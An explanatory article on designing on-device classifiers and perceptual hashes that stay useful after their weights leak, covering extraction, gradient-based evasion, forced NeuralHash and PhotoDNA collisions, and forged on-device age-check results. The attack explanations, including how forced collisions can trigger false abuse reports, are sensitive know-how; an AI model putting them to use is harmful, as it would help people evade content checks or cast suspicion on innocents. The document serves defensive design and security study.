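# Designing on-device models that stay useful after their weights leak

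## What an attacker gains from the weights of an on-device model

An on-device model is a machine-learning model that runs on a user's phone or computer, or in their browser, instead of on a company's server. For example, a messaging app can use a small image classifier on the phone to check each incoming picture before displaying it. The classifier computes a score for how likely the picture is to show something such as a graphic injury. If the score passes a threshold, the app blurs the picture and asks the recipient whether to open it. This result, which the phone reaches before it consults any server, is the local verdict.

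*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, lists three main reasons companies run such a check locally: sensitive data stay on the device, the answer comes faster because nothing travels to a server, and the feature works without a connection. Privacy probably matters most for the image check, because a server doing the same job would normally have to receive everyone's private pictures.

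To run a model on users' devices, a company has to give a copy to every user, and it cannot tell which users are honest. A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations and set by training. Together they determine what the model outputs. Extraction means recovering a usable copy of the model from an app, an operating system or a device's memory. An attacker who has extracted a model can run it on their own computer as often as they like, without a company server counting the attempts. They can also calculate values that the app never displays, the most useful of which is the gradient.

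### How a gradient tells the attacker what to change

Suppose the image check used only two features of a picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1: x₁, the share of dark red pixels, and x₂, the share of straight edges, which are common in pictures of streets and documents. Real classifiers work on many thousands of pixel values, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose also that training produced this score:

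score = 5x₁ − 2x₂ − 1

The model scores a picture as 5x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, where 5 and −2 are the weights on the features, and the app blurs any picture that scores above 0. A picture with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 2.5 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so the app blurs it.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes. For a linear score like this one, it consists of the weights themselves: (5, −2). An attacker who reads it knows that lowering x₁ brings the score down, that raising x₂ does so too, and that x₁ counts for two and a half times as much. He wants the picture to stay recognisable, so he limits himself to a change of 0.11 in each feature. He has four ways to use that allowance in full:

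| Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ | New score | What the app does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | shows the picture |
| −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.37 | blurs it |
| +0.11 | +0.11 | 1.03 | blurs it |
| +0.11 | −0.11 | 1.47 | blurs it |

One of the four works, and the attacker can identify it from the signs of the weights without any trials. The attacker can also calculate the smallest change needed from the weights. Moving both features by ε in the best direction lowers the score by (5 + 2)ε = 7ε, which exceeds 0.7 when ε is greater than 0.1.

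An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. If the alteration keeps the model from flagging something it should flag, the attacker has achieved evasion. The same method works equally well for deliberately causing a false positive, or false alarm. For example, a harmless picture with x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.5 scores −0.5. If the attacker raises x₁ by 0.08 and lowers x₂ by 0.08, the score becomes 0.06 and the app blurs the picture.

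With two features, an attacker who guesses which way to change each one gets both right one time in four. The advantage of knowing the gradient grows with the number of inputs. For example, a linear score over 10,000 pixel values might have weights that are all the same size w, some positive and some negative. Changing each pixel by ε in the right direction moves the score by 10,000wε. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only 100wε (the square root of 10,000, times wε). Knowing the weights therefore makes changes of the same size about a hundred times as effective, which is why changes too faint for a person to notice can reverse the model's decision.

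Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient computed for a picture is a good guide only to small changes in that picture. Attackers therefore work in small steps. They compute the gradient, use it to change the picture slightly, and repeat from the new picture. If the total change exceeds the limit they have set, they bring the picture back within it. This procedure, projected gradient descent, is a standard attack for someone with white-box access, meaning they have the weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, or knows nothing about the model at all. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment on models from real apps in which projected gradient descent succeeded in 89.03% of cases and ordinary black-box methods in 10.23%.

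### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack built on one model can also work on another that the attacker has never held, which is called transfer. Suppose another company's image check computes 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.4. The graphic picture from the example scores 0.4 on this check, and the altered version, with x₁ = 0.39 and x₂ = 0.51, scores −0.37. The alteration therefore defeats this check too, although the attacker worked it out on different weights. It fails against a check that computes 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 3.2, where the score drops only from 0.5 to 0.28, because straight edges now count towards a warning instead of against it. Transfer depends largely on how closely the gradients of the two models align.

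Models in real apps are often related to public ones, because many developers start from a public pretrained model and adjust it to their own task. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identifies the public model behind an app's classifier and uses it to build adversarial examples. The attack fooled 38 of 53 Android apps. They also describe researchers who attacked iPhone apps by using the Android versions of the same apps. An attacker can also work without the weights by recording the inputs and outputs of an app's model, training a substitute on those pairs, and attacking the substitute. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an average success rate of 66.60% for this method across ten real apps.

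These rates come from different apps and attack rules, so they cannot be used to rank the methods, and the 66.60% does not contradict the 10.23% for black-box attacks elsewhere. They do show that keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, since an attacker without them has a harder and less certain job but may still succeed.

### Extraction is the normal case

Extraction often begins with the app package, an archive that anyone can download and unpack. Model files tend to have recognisable names, such as those ending in .tflite for Google's mobile framework, so a simple scan finds them. Some developers encrypt the file, but the app must decrypt it to run the model, and an attacker who runs the app on his own phone can try to copy the decrypted model from memory. Other developers compile the model into machine code, which hides its structure from a casual reader. *NeuroDeX* (Li,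 Meng and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 88 compiled models almost exactly. Its copies of 8 quantised models, which store their weights as low-precision integers to save memory, were less exact, with an average top-1 accuracy (the share of inputs for which the first answer is correct) of 72%.

Figures from real apps support this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, report that one study extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and that extracting directly from the app package worked for 48.81% of models. DeMistify, an automated tool, reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 leading apps. According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, most on-device models have no protection because their developers know little about model theft. Their own tool, which adds ownership marks to models after release, has to extract and rewrite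 each model, and it succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. An older survey by Sun and colleagues, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), found that 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected and that simple techniques recovered models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, which means models could be taken from about four in five apps overall.

Some evidence favours the defender. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that extraction from memory, or through side channels such as timing and power use, works on test benches but frequently fails on real apps. In a pilot study for *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues found that an earlier memory-based method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, sometimes because the copy lacked the information needed to use it and sometimes because the developer had written a private decryption routine. Disguising the weights and the links between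 operations also helps. DynaMO, a tool that does this, cut weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52%, according to the *SoK* review by Huang and colleagues.

A designer should still plan for the leak. Those failure rates are averages over many apps, most of which nobody had a strong reason to attack. A content check that sits on millions of phones for years will attract repeated attempts, and the first person to succeed can publish the model or the method used to extract it. This happened to NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching model, in 2021. The *SoK* review also points out that a disguised model must still compute the original function whenever the app runs it, so an attacker can try to reconstruct the model from its intermediate states. Trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that the rest of the phone cannot read, offer stronger protection, but phones still lack a widely adopted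 way to run many kinds of models inside them.

The research literature offers little help with attacks that follow the theft of a model. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the defence papers deal with model theft, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers cover adversarial attacks, but the reviewers found no on-device defence paper that addresses them. Part of this gap comes from the search, because the defence query included obfuscation, trusted execution and model protection but not adversarial robustness, a large field whose papers seldom mention phones.

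### Device owners and outside senders

Before choosing any defence, the designer has to name the attacker, because two people can hold the same weights and have quite different powers.

A device owner controls the device on which the model runs. Usually he is the ordinary user, although someone who has taken over another person's phone can do the same things. He can change the software, so he has little need of adversarial examples:

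- He can remove the step that calls the model, so that the app checks nothing.
- He can alter the picture on its way to the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that researchers did this successfully in 81.56% of 320 Android apps, and needed no knowledge of the models.
- He can tamper with the model. DeepPayload, an attack in the same review, inserted a hidden branch that changes the output when a chosen trigger appears, and it worked on 54 of 116 apps.
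- He can let the model run correctly and then replace its result.

Hardening the weights does not stop an attacker who can discard the model's output, even if the classifier always returns the right answer. Checks that verify the model before it runs have a similar weakness if they are part of the app. Huang and colleagues warn in their *SoK* review that attackers can reverse engineer, repackage or instrument such client-side code after release.

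Online age checks provide a documented case of a forged result. k-ID, a Singapore company that arranges age checks for Discord and other platforms, offers a method in which software analyses the user's face on their own device. Biometric Update's *Discord age assurance vendor trial raises questions about transparency* quotes the company's privacy policy, under which neither k-ID nor its service providers collect photos through this method: "We only receive the results of the process." This is good for privacy, but the server has to rely on whatever the device reports.

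ilsoftware.it's *Discord e Twitch, verifica età aggirata con metadati falsi* describes how independent researchers exploited the dependence. They worked out how the genuine software packages its measurements of a face, made up measurements that fitted the expected pattern, and packaged them in the same way. The server treated the forged data as valid. Encryption was no obstacle. It protects a message against third parties, and in this case the person sending the message was the attacker, with a working copy of the software to study. What the system lacked, on the site's account, was hardware attestation or a signature from the client, either of which would have given the server some evidence that real software on a real device had produced the data. The accuracy of the face model played no part in the bypass.

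Vendors know about the problem. Help Net Security's *Incode brings on-device processing to age estimation for privacy-focused verification* (2026) describes a product from another company, Incode, that sends the estimated age together with metadata for detecting a fake camera feed or a replayed video. The metadata help only if the server can verify that the genuine software produced them. Running the model on a server doesn't fully remove the difficulty either. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) examined systems in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. The device owner can't reach the server's model but still controls the phone that supplies the pictures.

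This matters wherever the user is the person the check is meant to stop. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a security assessment of age checks on adult websites in four European countries, concluded that many of the checks are closer to compliance measures than to robust protection. The study also included checks that use identity documents and credit cards, so its conclusion applies to much more than on-device models.

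Unlike the device's owner, an outside sender cannot change the software on the device that receives his content. To get a graphic picture past the recipient's image check, he has to fool an unmodified model with the file alone, and the weights help him a great deal. He can get them from his own phone, which carries the same model, and adjust the picture there until it passes before sending it. The number of attempts does not matter with a local copy, but an attacker who queries a live service has to keep it low because the operator may notice him. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on an Android malware detector that needed 77 queries on average, where earlier methods needed more than 1,000.

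Huang and colleagues regard control over a model's inputs as a strong assumption on phones, because users normally decide what goes in, and they stress that a copy of the model does not by itself give an attacker that control. Their objection holds for an app that examines a photo of the user's own skin, but much less for a check on incoming messages, which exists to judge files from other people. A messaging service may remove a faint alteration when it compresses or resizes pictures, but an attacker who sends pictures can apply the same compression in his own tests and keep the alterations that survive it.

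Two people who want to exchange forbidden pictures can each disable the check on their own phone, and a better model will not prevent this. Protecting against an outside sender makes sense when the recipient wants the check to work.

### Which errors the designer must care about

Each attacker can try to cause two kinds of error, which harm different people. One is missed content, where the model fails to flag something it should, and the other is a false alarm, where it flags something innocent.

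| | Missed content | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Device owner | In a warning feature, only himself, since he has given up his own protection. In an age check or a check for illegal material, the people whom the rule protects and the service that relies on the result. | Mostly himself. If alarms go to a server, also the staff who review them and the users whose genuine cases wait longer. |
| Outside sender | The recipient, who sees what the feature should have blurred. | The recipient, who loses sight of an innocent picture or, if alarms lead to reports, comes under suspicion. Reviewers lose time as well. |

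Which cells in the table matter depends on the product. For the phone that blurs graphic pictures, the designer can ignore device owners who turn off their own warnings and should concentrate on the pictures that outside senders get past the filter. The recipient can dismiss a forced false alarm with one tap. If the same phone reported matches to the company or the police, forced false alarms would become the most serious attack in the table. For an age check, nearly all of the problem is device owners evading the check, and they could still forge the result even if the face model were hardened against altered pictures.

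A model stays useful after its weights leak if the rate of errors in the cells that matter, and the harm each error does, stay tolerable. The error rate depends on how often people attack the model and on the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under stated limits, such as how much he may alter a picture. The designer should measure the success rate with an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows the defence in full. Multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per error gives a rough estimate of the harm from attacks in each cell. Ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures add to that harm.

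Suppose outside senders make 1,000 attempts a month to fool the model and 40% succeed. If they are trying to get unwanted pictures past the blurring feature, 400 get through and the app blurs the other 600, so the feature may well still be worth having. If they are trying to trigger false alarms and every alarm goes to the police without further checks, the police receive 400 false reports a month.

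## Collisions and evasion after NeuralHash was extracted

NeuralHash is the model Apple built to recognise known child sexual abuse material among pictures uploaded to iCloud Photos. It is a perceptual hash, a function that gives pictures that look alike equal or close short codes. The phone computes a code for each picture, and the system compares it with a list of codes from illegal pictures that child-protection organisations have already identified. A perceptual hash therefore only detects copies of listed pictures, unlike a classifier, which judges what a picture shows.

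A cryptographic hash, which programs use to verify that a file is intact, gives an entirely different code when a single pixel changes. Anyone could keep a listed picture from matching by saving it again at a different quality. A perceptual hash has to tolerate such changes, which makes two attacks possible. In evasion, the attacker alters a listed picture until its code no longer matches. In a forced collision, the attacker alters an innocent picture until its code matches a listed one.

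### How NeuralHash turns a picture into 96 bits

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe the calculation:

1. The device resizes the picture to 360 × 360 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 388,800 numbers.
2. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns these into 128 numbers that describe the picture's visual features. The network is a modified MobileNetV3, a compact design for phones.
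3. A fixed matrix combines the 128 numbers into 96 sums. Each positive sum gives a 1 and each negative sum a 0, so the hash has 96 bits.

The network gets its tolerance from training on pairs of pictures. Training moves the 128 numbers for a picture closer to those for an altered version of it, such as a rescaled copy, and moves the numbers for unrelated pictures apart. Apple has not published the training data.

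The last step has a simple geometric meaning. The 128 numbers are the coordinates of a point, and each of the 96 sums corresponds to a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the space in two. Each bit records which side of one boundary the point is on. Suppose the network gave only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and there were three boundaries, which in two dimensions are straight lines:

- Bit 1 is 1 if 2z₁ − z₂ is positive.
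- Bit 2 is 1 if z₁ + z₂ is positive.
- Bit 3 is 1 if −z₁ + 3z₂ is positive.

| Picture | z₁, z₂ | The three sums | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed picture | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 | 111 |
| Listed picture, compressed | 0.58, 0.26 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.20 | 111 |
| Listed picture, altered to evade | 0.63, 0.19 | 1.07, 0.82, −0.06 | 110 |
| Unrelated picture | −0.50, 0.70 | −1.70, 0.20, 2.60 | 011 |
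| Unrelated picture, altered to collide | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.10, 1.10, 1.70 | 111 |

Compression moves the listed picture slightly but not across any line, so its hash stays the same. The picture is close to the third line, so a small push across that line flips the third bit. The unrelated picture has to move further to collide, but it only has to end up on the same side of every line as the listed picture, not near it.

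An attacker can't set z₁ and z₂ directly, but he can use the gradient to find which pixels to change. In the real model, he can adjust 388,800 pixel values and needs to get only 96 signs right.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits in which they differ. The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half of their bits, which is 48 for NeuralHash.

### From announcement to collision in August 2021

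Apple announced the system and published a technical summary in August 2021. On 18 August, the security writer Schneier (2021) reported in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that someone had found NeuralHash already present in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system, and rebuilt it. He also reported the first collision, two images with the same hash.

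*neuralhash collisions* (2021), a 19 August post by the computer-vision company Roboflow, also dates the news of the extraction to 18 August. The first collision therefore followed within hours, or at most days. Apple replied that a separate model on its servers would check every match before a person looked at it. By 19 August, the artificial collisions looked much more like real photographs than the first ones had.

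Attackers could extract NeuralHash before the scanning feature was running because Apple had already shipped the model. A designer should therefore count a model as leaked from the day it reaches users' devices, even if the feature that needs it is still switched off.

Struppek and colleagues later took their own copy of NeuralHash from a Mac, extracted the weights and the matrix, and rebuilt the network in standard research software. Its hashes for 100,000 images differed from those of a separately extracted copy in one of 9.6 million bits.

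### What the weights made possible

An attacker needs target hashes to force collisions. Apple's list was available on devices only in encrypted form, so Struppek and colleagues made a stand-in list from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They then took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found the closest hash on the dog list for each. They used gradients to alter each picture in small steps until all 96 bits of its hash matched the target, with a penalty for visible changes.

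The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the pictures. The altered versions had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.965, where 1 means identical. Most altered pictures had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

The success rate is for an attacker who tries to match any entry on the list. If hashes were random, the closest of 20,580 entries would differ from a given picture's hash in roughly 29 bits, and a particular entry would differ in about 48. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm can use any entry, so the experiment is realistic in allowing any match. It is less realistic in giving the attacker the list. Struppek and colleagues respond that someone who already has illegal pictures can compute their hashes with the extracted model, and that some of those hashes will probably be on the real list. Encrypting the list therefore makes forced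 collisions harder but does not rule them out.

Forced collisions are useful to an outside sender, who can send the altered pictures to other people. A device owner would have more use for evasion, but could avoid Apple's check more easily by not uploading the pictures to iCloud Photos, since the check covered only those uploads.

In the evasion experiment, Struppek and colleagues changed the hashes of all 10,000 pictures. This took about five steps per picture on average, compared with about 1,190 for a collision. The alterations were barely visible, with a similarity to the originals of 0.9999. When the alterations were limited to a few pixels, they still changed the hashes of 98.21% of the pictures, altering 21.5 pixels on average.

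These figures count any change in the hash as a success, because the researchers set the minimum distance to zero and stopped as soon as one of the 96 bits flipped. A one-bit change is enough to defeat a system that requires an exact match, but it would not defeat one that also accepts close hashes, such as those that differ in up to ten bits.

The researchers therefore repeated the attack, requiring more of the hash bits to change, up to half of them, and still succeeded with every picture. This took larger alterations, but the average similarity at the highest setting was still 0.96, about the same as for the forced collisions. A copy whose hash differs from the original's in half of the bits is no closer to it than an unrelated picture would be. A matching rule loose enough to catch such a copy would also flag about half of all unrelated pictures, so changing the rule cannot stop this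 attack.

People can sometimes evade NeuralHash without its weights. Struppek and colleagues also applied routine edits to 1.28 million pictures. Moderate compression changed about 2% of the hash's 96 bits, but some other edits available in any photo editor changed more than 30%. They expect that training the network on attacked images might make it more robust, though never entirely secure.

### Hashes that contain no neural network

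Neural networks are convenient targets because their operations have gradients. Older perceptual hashes use hand-written rules. Microsoft released the best known, PhotoDNA, in 2009 and kept its design secret. Meta followed in 2019 with PDQ, whose design is public. If only neural hashes were vulnerable, a designer could ship one of these instead.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested evasion on hand-written hashes, including PDQ. Their black-box attacks evaded detection for more than 99.9% of images while preserving the content. A looser matching rule would force attackers to make larger changes, but they found that a rule loose enough to help would probably flag more than one billion images a day for decryption.

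Forced collisions are harder than evasion because the attacker has to reach a particular hash instead of just moving away from one. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) produced them for both PDQ and PhotoDNA, using a leaked copy of the PhotoDNA program. They estimated the missing gradient from outputs alone. They made many small random changes to a picture, measured how each one affected the distance to the target hash, and averaged the results to find a useful direction. They needed the target hash but not the picture it came from.

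PDQ resisted attacks somewhat better than PhotoDNA, although its specification includes no guarantee that it would. The researchers consider NeuralHash an easier target because it is an ordinary neural network and standard methods work on it directly.

Estimating gradients takes a lot of computing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *Atkscopes* (2025) that the method of Prokos and colleagues needs about four hours on a graphics processor to force one PhotoDNA match. They attribute this to earlier attacks adjusting individual pixels, while the hashes measure patterns over larger areas. pHash (another hand-written hash) and PDQ measure them across the whole picture, and PhotoDNA measures them within the cells of a 6 × 6 grid. Their attack, AtkScopes, can adjust regions of any size. It produced evasion and forced matches on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, with higher success rates and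 less computing than earlier attacks. They assume that the attacker knows how close two hashes must be to match and, for a forced match, has a listed hash.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, point out that attacks transfer readily between perceptual hashes. They also cite successful evasion of server-only scanners that limit the number of queries.

Madden and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were significantly robust against black-box attackers who face realistic limits on how often they can query the hash and how much they can distort the picture. They attribute part of this robustness to random variation in the hashes. The result is encouraging for a hash that stays on a server, but much less so for one on a phone, where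 attackers can query it without limit.

Secrecy did not protect PhotoDNA permanently either. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, note that attacks followed soon after PhotoDNA leaked. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, have since written a mathematical function that reproduces its outputs on a large set of images, and conclude that both false matches and evasion are easy to achieve.

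### Collisions between unaltered pictures

Some pictures collide although nobody has altered them. How often this should happen follows from a standard calculation, the birthday bound.

Suppose a hash gives every picture a random 96-bit code. Any two pictures then collide with probability 1/2⁹⁶. N pictures form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about N²/2, so the expected number of collisions is about N²/2⁹⁷, which reaches 1 when N is about 2⁴⁸·⁵. By the usual rule of thumb, which leaves out the factor of one half, the first collision should come after about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion. The exponent is half the number of bits because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

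Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They found the first exact collision between visibly different pictures after about 2¹⁶ evaluations, or roughly 70,000 pictures, and 12 such collisions in the whole set. They used no gradients and no knowledge of the design. They found no such collisions in an equally large set of pictures without people.

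They trace the difference to how often each bit is 1. If a bit is 1 for a share p of all pictures, two pictures agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for p = 0.5 and 0.68 for p = 0.8. If the bits are independent, multiplying these probabilities over all 96 bits gives the chance of a full collision. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of pictures. This bias alone would reduce the expected number of pictures before the first collision from 2⁴⁸ to about 2⁴³·⁵.

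The remaining drop comes mainly from bits that depend on one another. In the toy example, two lines that almost coincided would put nearly every picture on the same side of both, so the second bit would add almost no information. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often each pair of bits agreed, which should be about half the time. On faces, 14% of the pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% on pictures without people. This is probably because faces resemble one another, so their points fall in a small part of the 128-dimensional space, where few boundaries separate them.

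The 202,599 face pictures form about 20.5 billion pairs, and twelve of those pairs collided. That is one in 1.7 billion, or about 1/2³⁰·⁷, so on faces the 96-bit hash collides about as often as a random hash of about 31 bits.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present their collisions as the first natural exact ones in NeuralHash, but Roboflow had published two in August 2021. Roboflow found them among the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet. One pair was a nail and a ski, and the other was a hatchet and a nematode worm. Roboflow gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but this counts each pair twice, and the correct rate is 2 in about 1 trillion. At that rate, a set of 202,599 general pictures would contain 0.04 collisions on average, which is consistent with Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel finding none in pictures without people. Together, the two studies suggest that two pictures of faces collide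 about 300 times as often as two general pictures.

If the list held a million hashes of pictures similar to the celebrity faces, an innocent face picture would match one of them by chance about once in 1,700 cases. Apple had reported a far lower rate, three false matches among 100 million test pictures, but that test may have contained fewer faces, and the size of the list is unknown. Apple also claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year. That figure depended on requiring several matches before anything happened, so these collisions alone do not refute it.

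The face collection is also narrow, consisting mostly of celebrities photographed from the front, more than 70% of them white. The researchers had no access to real abuse material. The true rate could differ in either direction.

NeuralHash also missed many copies. The face collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and the model gave different hashes for about two thirds of them. This is a strict test because it counts pictures of the same person in a very similar pose as near-duplicates and requires their hashes to match exactly. Accepting close hashes would catch more copies but also create more false matches.

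PhotoDNA has 1,152 bits, 12 times as many, but the extra length did not prevent false matches on faces. It compares hashes by distance and counts a pair as a match below a threshold. Microsoft hasn't disclosed its threshold, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tried two values that earlier research had recommended:

| Threshold | False matches among 202,599 faces | Pictures before the first one | Near-duplicates missed |
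|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | about 2¹⁷ | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | about 2¹⁴·⁶ | 17.8% |

One false match at 150 is too few to estimate a precise rate, but the increase to 32 at 175 shows how quickly errors rise when the threshold is loosened. PhotoDNA's official estimate is at most one false positive in 50 billion, a figure the European Commission repeated in 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 statement by one of PhotoDNA's creators that did not explain how it was derived. Microsoft did not dispute that their results apply to the version in use.

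### Which weaknesses came from the leak

Extraction gave attackers white-box access to NeuralHash, but Apple had already given every device owner a copy to run.

Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, tested what an attacker can do by running the model alone. They found that the hash changes almost linearly as one picture gradually turns into another, so an attacker can predict roughly how an alteration will affect it. They used this to change the hashes of all 10,000 pictures they tested, while the altered pictures kept an average similarity of 0.981 to the originals. They could not force an exact collision, but their best attempts matched the target in an average of about 77 of 96 bits (80%).

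Their failure doesn't prove that forced collisions require the weights. Prokos and colleagues estimated gradients from outputs for hashes that are harder to attack than NeuralHash, so an attacker with enough computing time could probably do the same for NeuralHash.

| Weakness of NeuralHash | What it requires | What the leak added |
|---|---|---|
| Forced exact collisions | A listed hash and a copy to run | Gradients, which made the attack quick and practical |
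| Evasion with barely visible changes | A copy to run | Fainter changes, found in a few steps |
| Evasion with routine edits | A photo editor | A way to check in advance that the edit worked |
| Collisions between unaltered pictures | Nothing | Nothing, except that outsiders could measure them |
| Missed copies | Nothing | Nothing, except that outsiders could measure them |

A model that never left the server would still have the last three weaknesses, and keeping the weights secret on the device would only make the first two harder to exploit.

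Bhatia and Meng propose passing the 96 bits through a final cryptographic hash. Hashes that differ in even one bit then look unrelated, so an attacker who sees only the final result can't tell whether he is getting closer to a collision. The change doesn't prevent evasion, as they acknowledge, and it rules out matching by closeness. An attacker with the extracted model can also read the 96 bits before the last step and continue as before.

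A longer hash might reduce accidental collisions if its bits were well distributed, but PhotoDNA's are not. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that a longer hash would also reveal more about the picture. Even NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes reveal something about a picture's content. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a picture's category from its hash alone, and it picked the right one of 85 categories 8.76% of the time, compared with 1.18% for random guesses.

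### What became of Apple's system

Apple postponed the launch after strong criticism of the system's privacy and security, and in December 2022 it announced that it had cancelled the plan to scan users' photos for abuse material. The criticism went well beyond collisions, as many opponents feared that governments would get other material added to the list, which improving the hash would not prevent.

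The model itself stayed on Apple's devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the copy for their main experiments from an iPhone running iOS 16.2. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the model files on Macs with a lower-precision version. Apple has not explained the change or disclosed what NeuralHash is now used for.

When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrote their paper, nobody had reverse-engineered the new version, so the published white-box attacks did not apply to it directly. The two researchers could still run it with the files on a Mac. It again produced 12 collisions among the unaltered faces, and on lightly blurred faces the number rose from 12 to 50. Apple told them it had reproduced all of their results and was investigating solutions.

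## Deciding what a local verdict may do on its own

An attacker who forces a match, or gets a picture past a classifier, has caused a wrong local verdict. The harm depends on what the device or the company does in response, so a designer can reduce the harm by giving the verdict less power, even without improving the model. The table lists five powers a verdict can have, from weakest to strongest, and the harm from each kind of error once attackers have the weights and can cause errors deliberately.

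| Power | Forced false alarm | Missed item |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or warn: the user can carry on with a tap | A moment's annoyance, and less trust in the next warning | The user sees the content without warning |
| Ask the user: the answer has a lasting effect, such as unsubscribing | The user may give up an honest sender or site | The user never gets the question |
| Request a server check: a second model decides | Server time, and some innocent content or data about it leaves the device | The server never examines the item |
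| Block: the user cannot override the verdict | The user loses an innocent message or page, perhaps without knowing | The content arrives, and the user may trust it because the filter let it through |
| Report: the device or company tells someone else | An innocent person comes under suspicion, and reviewers lose time | An offender goes unreported |

False alarms do much more harm towards the bottom of the table, as the earlier comparison between a blurred picture and a police report showed. The harm from a missed item rises less, because the content gets through in every row and the rows differ mainly in how much people had relied on the check.

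Even a blur loses its value if attackers trigger it often enough. If a recipient gets two justified warnings a month and an attacker forces 18 false ones, nine out of ten are false, and the recipient will probably start tapping through all of them.

*How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025) describes a feature that lets the user decide what to do when a model in Chrome flags a website's notification on an Android phone. The user can unsubscribe or view the hidden content, and can also allow future notifications from that site. If an attacker forces a false alarm, the site loses a subscriber at worst.

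Google has also written code for a stronger response, though it may not have turned it on. Chromium (2017), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, has a switch for it in a source file that developers still update. With the switch on, Chrome withdraws a site's permission to send notifications after the local model finds several of them suspicious within a set period. Sites that the person uses a lot are exempt, as a guard against false alarms. If a chat site's notifications quote messages from strangers, a stranger could word a few messages to set off the model, and the recipient would lose the site's notifications. The exemption would probably protect the sites that people would miss most.

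### Communication Safety and the notified parent

Apple's Communication Safety analyses pictures and videos on a child's device, blurs those that appear to contain nudity, and offers the child advice and ways to get help. From iOS 27 it also covers gore and violence. According to Apple's support page, the company receives neither the pictures nor any indication that the feature has flagged one.

In a security review published before the launch, Apple (2021) considered what an attacker could achieve with an adversarial picture. Apple reasoned that a false alarm can do little damage because no data leaves the device automatically or silently. A child aged 13 to 17 who opens a harmless picture that the classifier has flagged just sees that picture.

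Children under 13 were a harder case, because Apple planned to let their parents opt in to notifications. The phone would warn the child twice, the second time explaining that going ahead would notify the parents. Nobody would be notified if the child stopped. Apple argued that parents notified about a harmless picture could confirm it was harmless, because the phone would keep it.

That only helps if the parents look before they react. The notification did not include the picture, so a parent would first read that the child had opened something sexually explicit, and would discover the mistake only later, by looking at the child's phone. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that wrongly telling a parent that a child is sending explicit material could lead to real danger. Scientific American's *Apple’s New Child Safety Technology Might Harm More Kids Than It Helps* raised the related objection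 that not all parents keep their children safe.

The attacker also chooses the picture, and Apple's remedy requires the parents to look at it. A picture without nudity can still get a child into trouble, for example by revealing a friendship the parents have forbidden.

The two warnings give the child some protection. Without the weights, an attacker could still set off a notification by sending an explicit picture, but many children would heed the warnings. With the weights, he can prepare a harmless picture that sets off the same warnings, then truthfully tell the child that the phone has made a mistake. Apple's argument therefore works for teenagers, whose phones would only have shown them an unnecessary warning. It is much weaker for younger children, because the harm depends on how a parent reacts to the notification.

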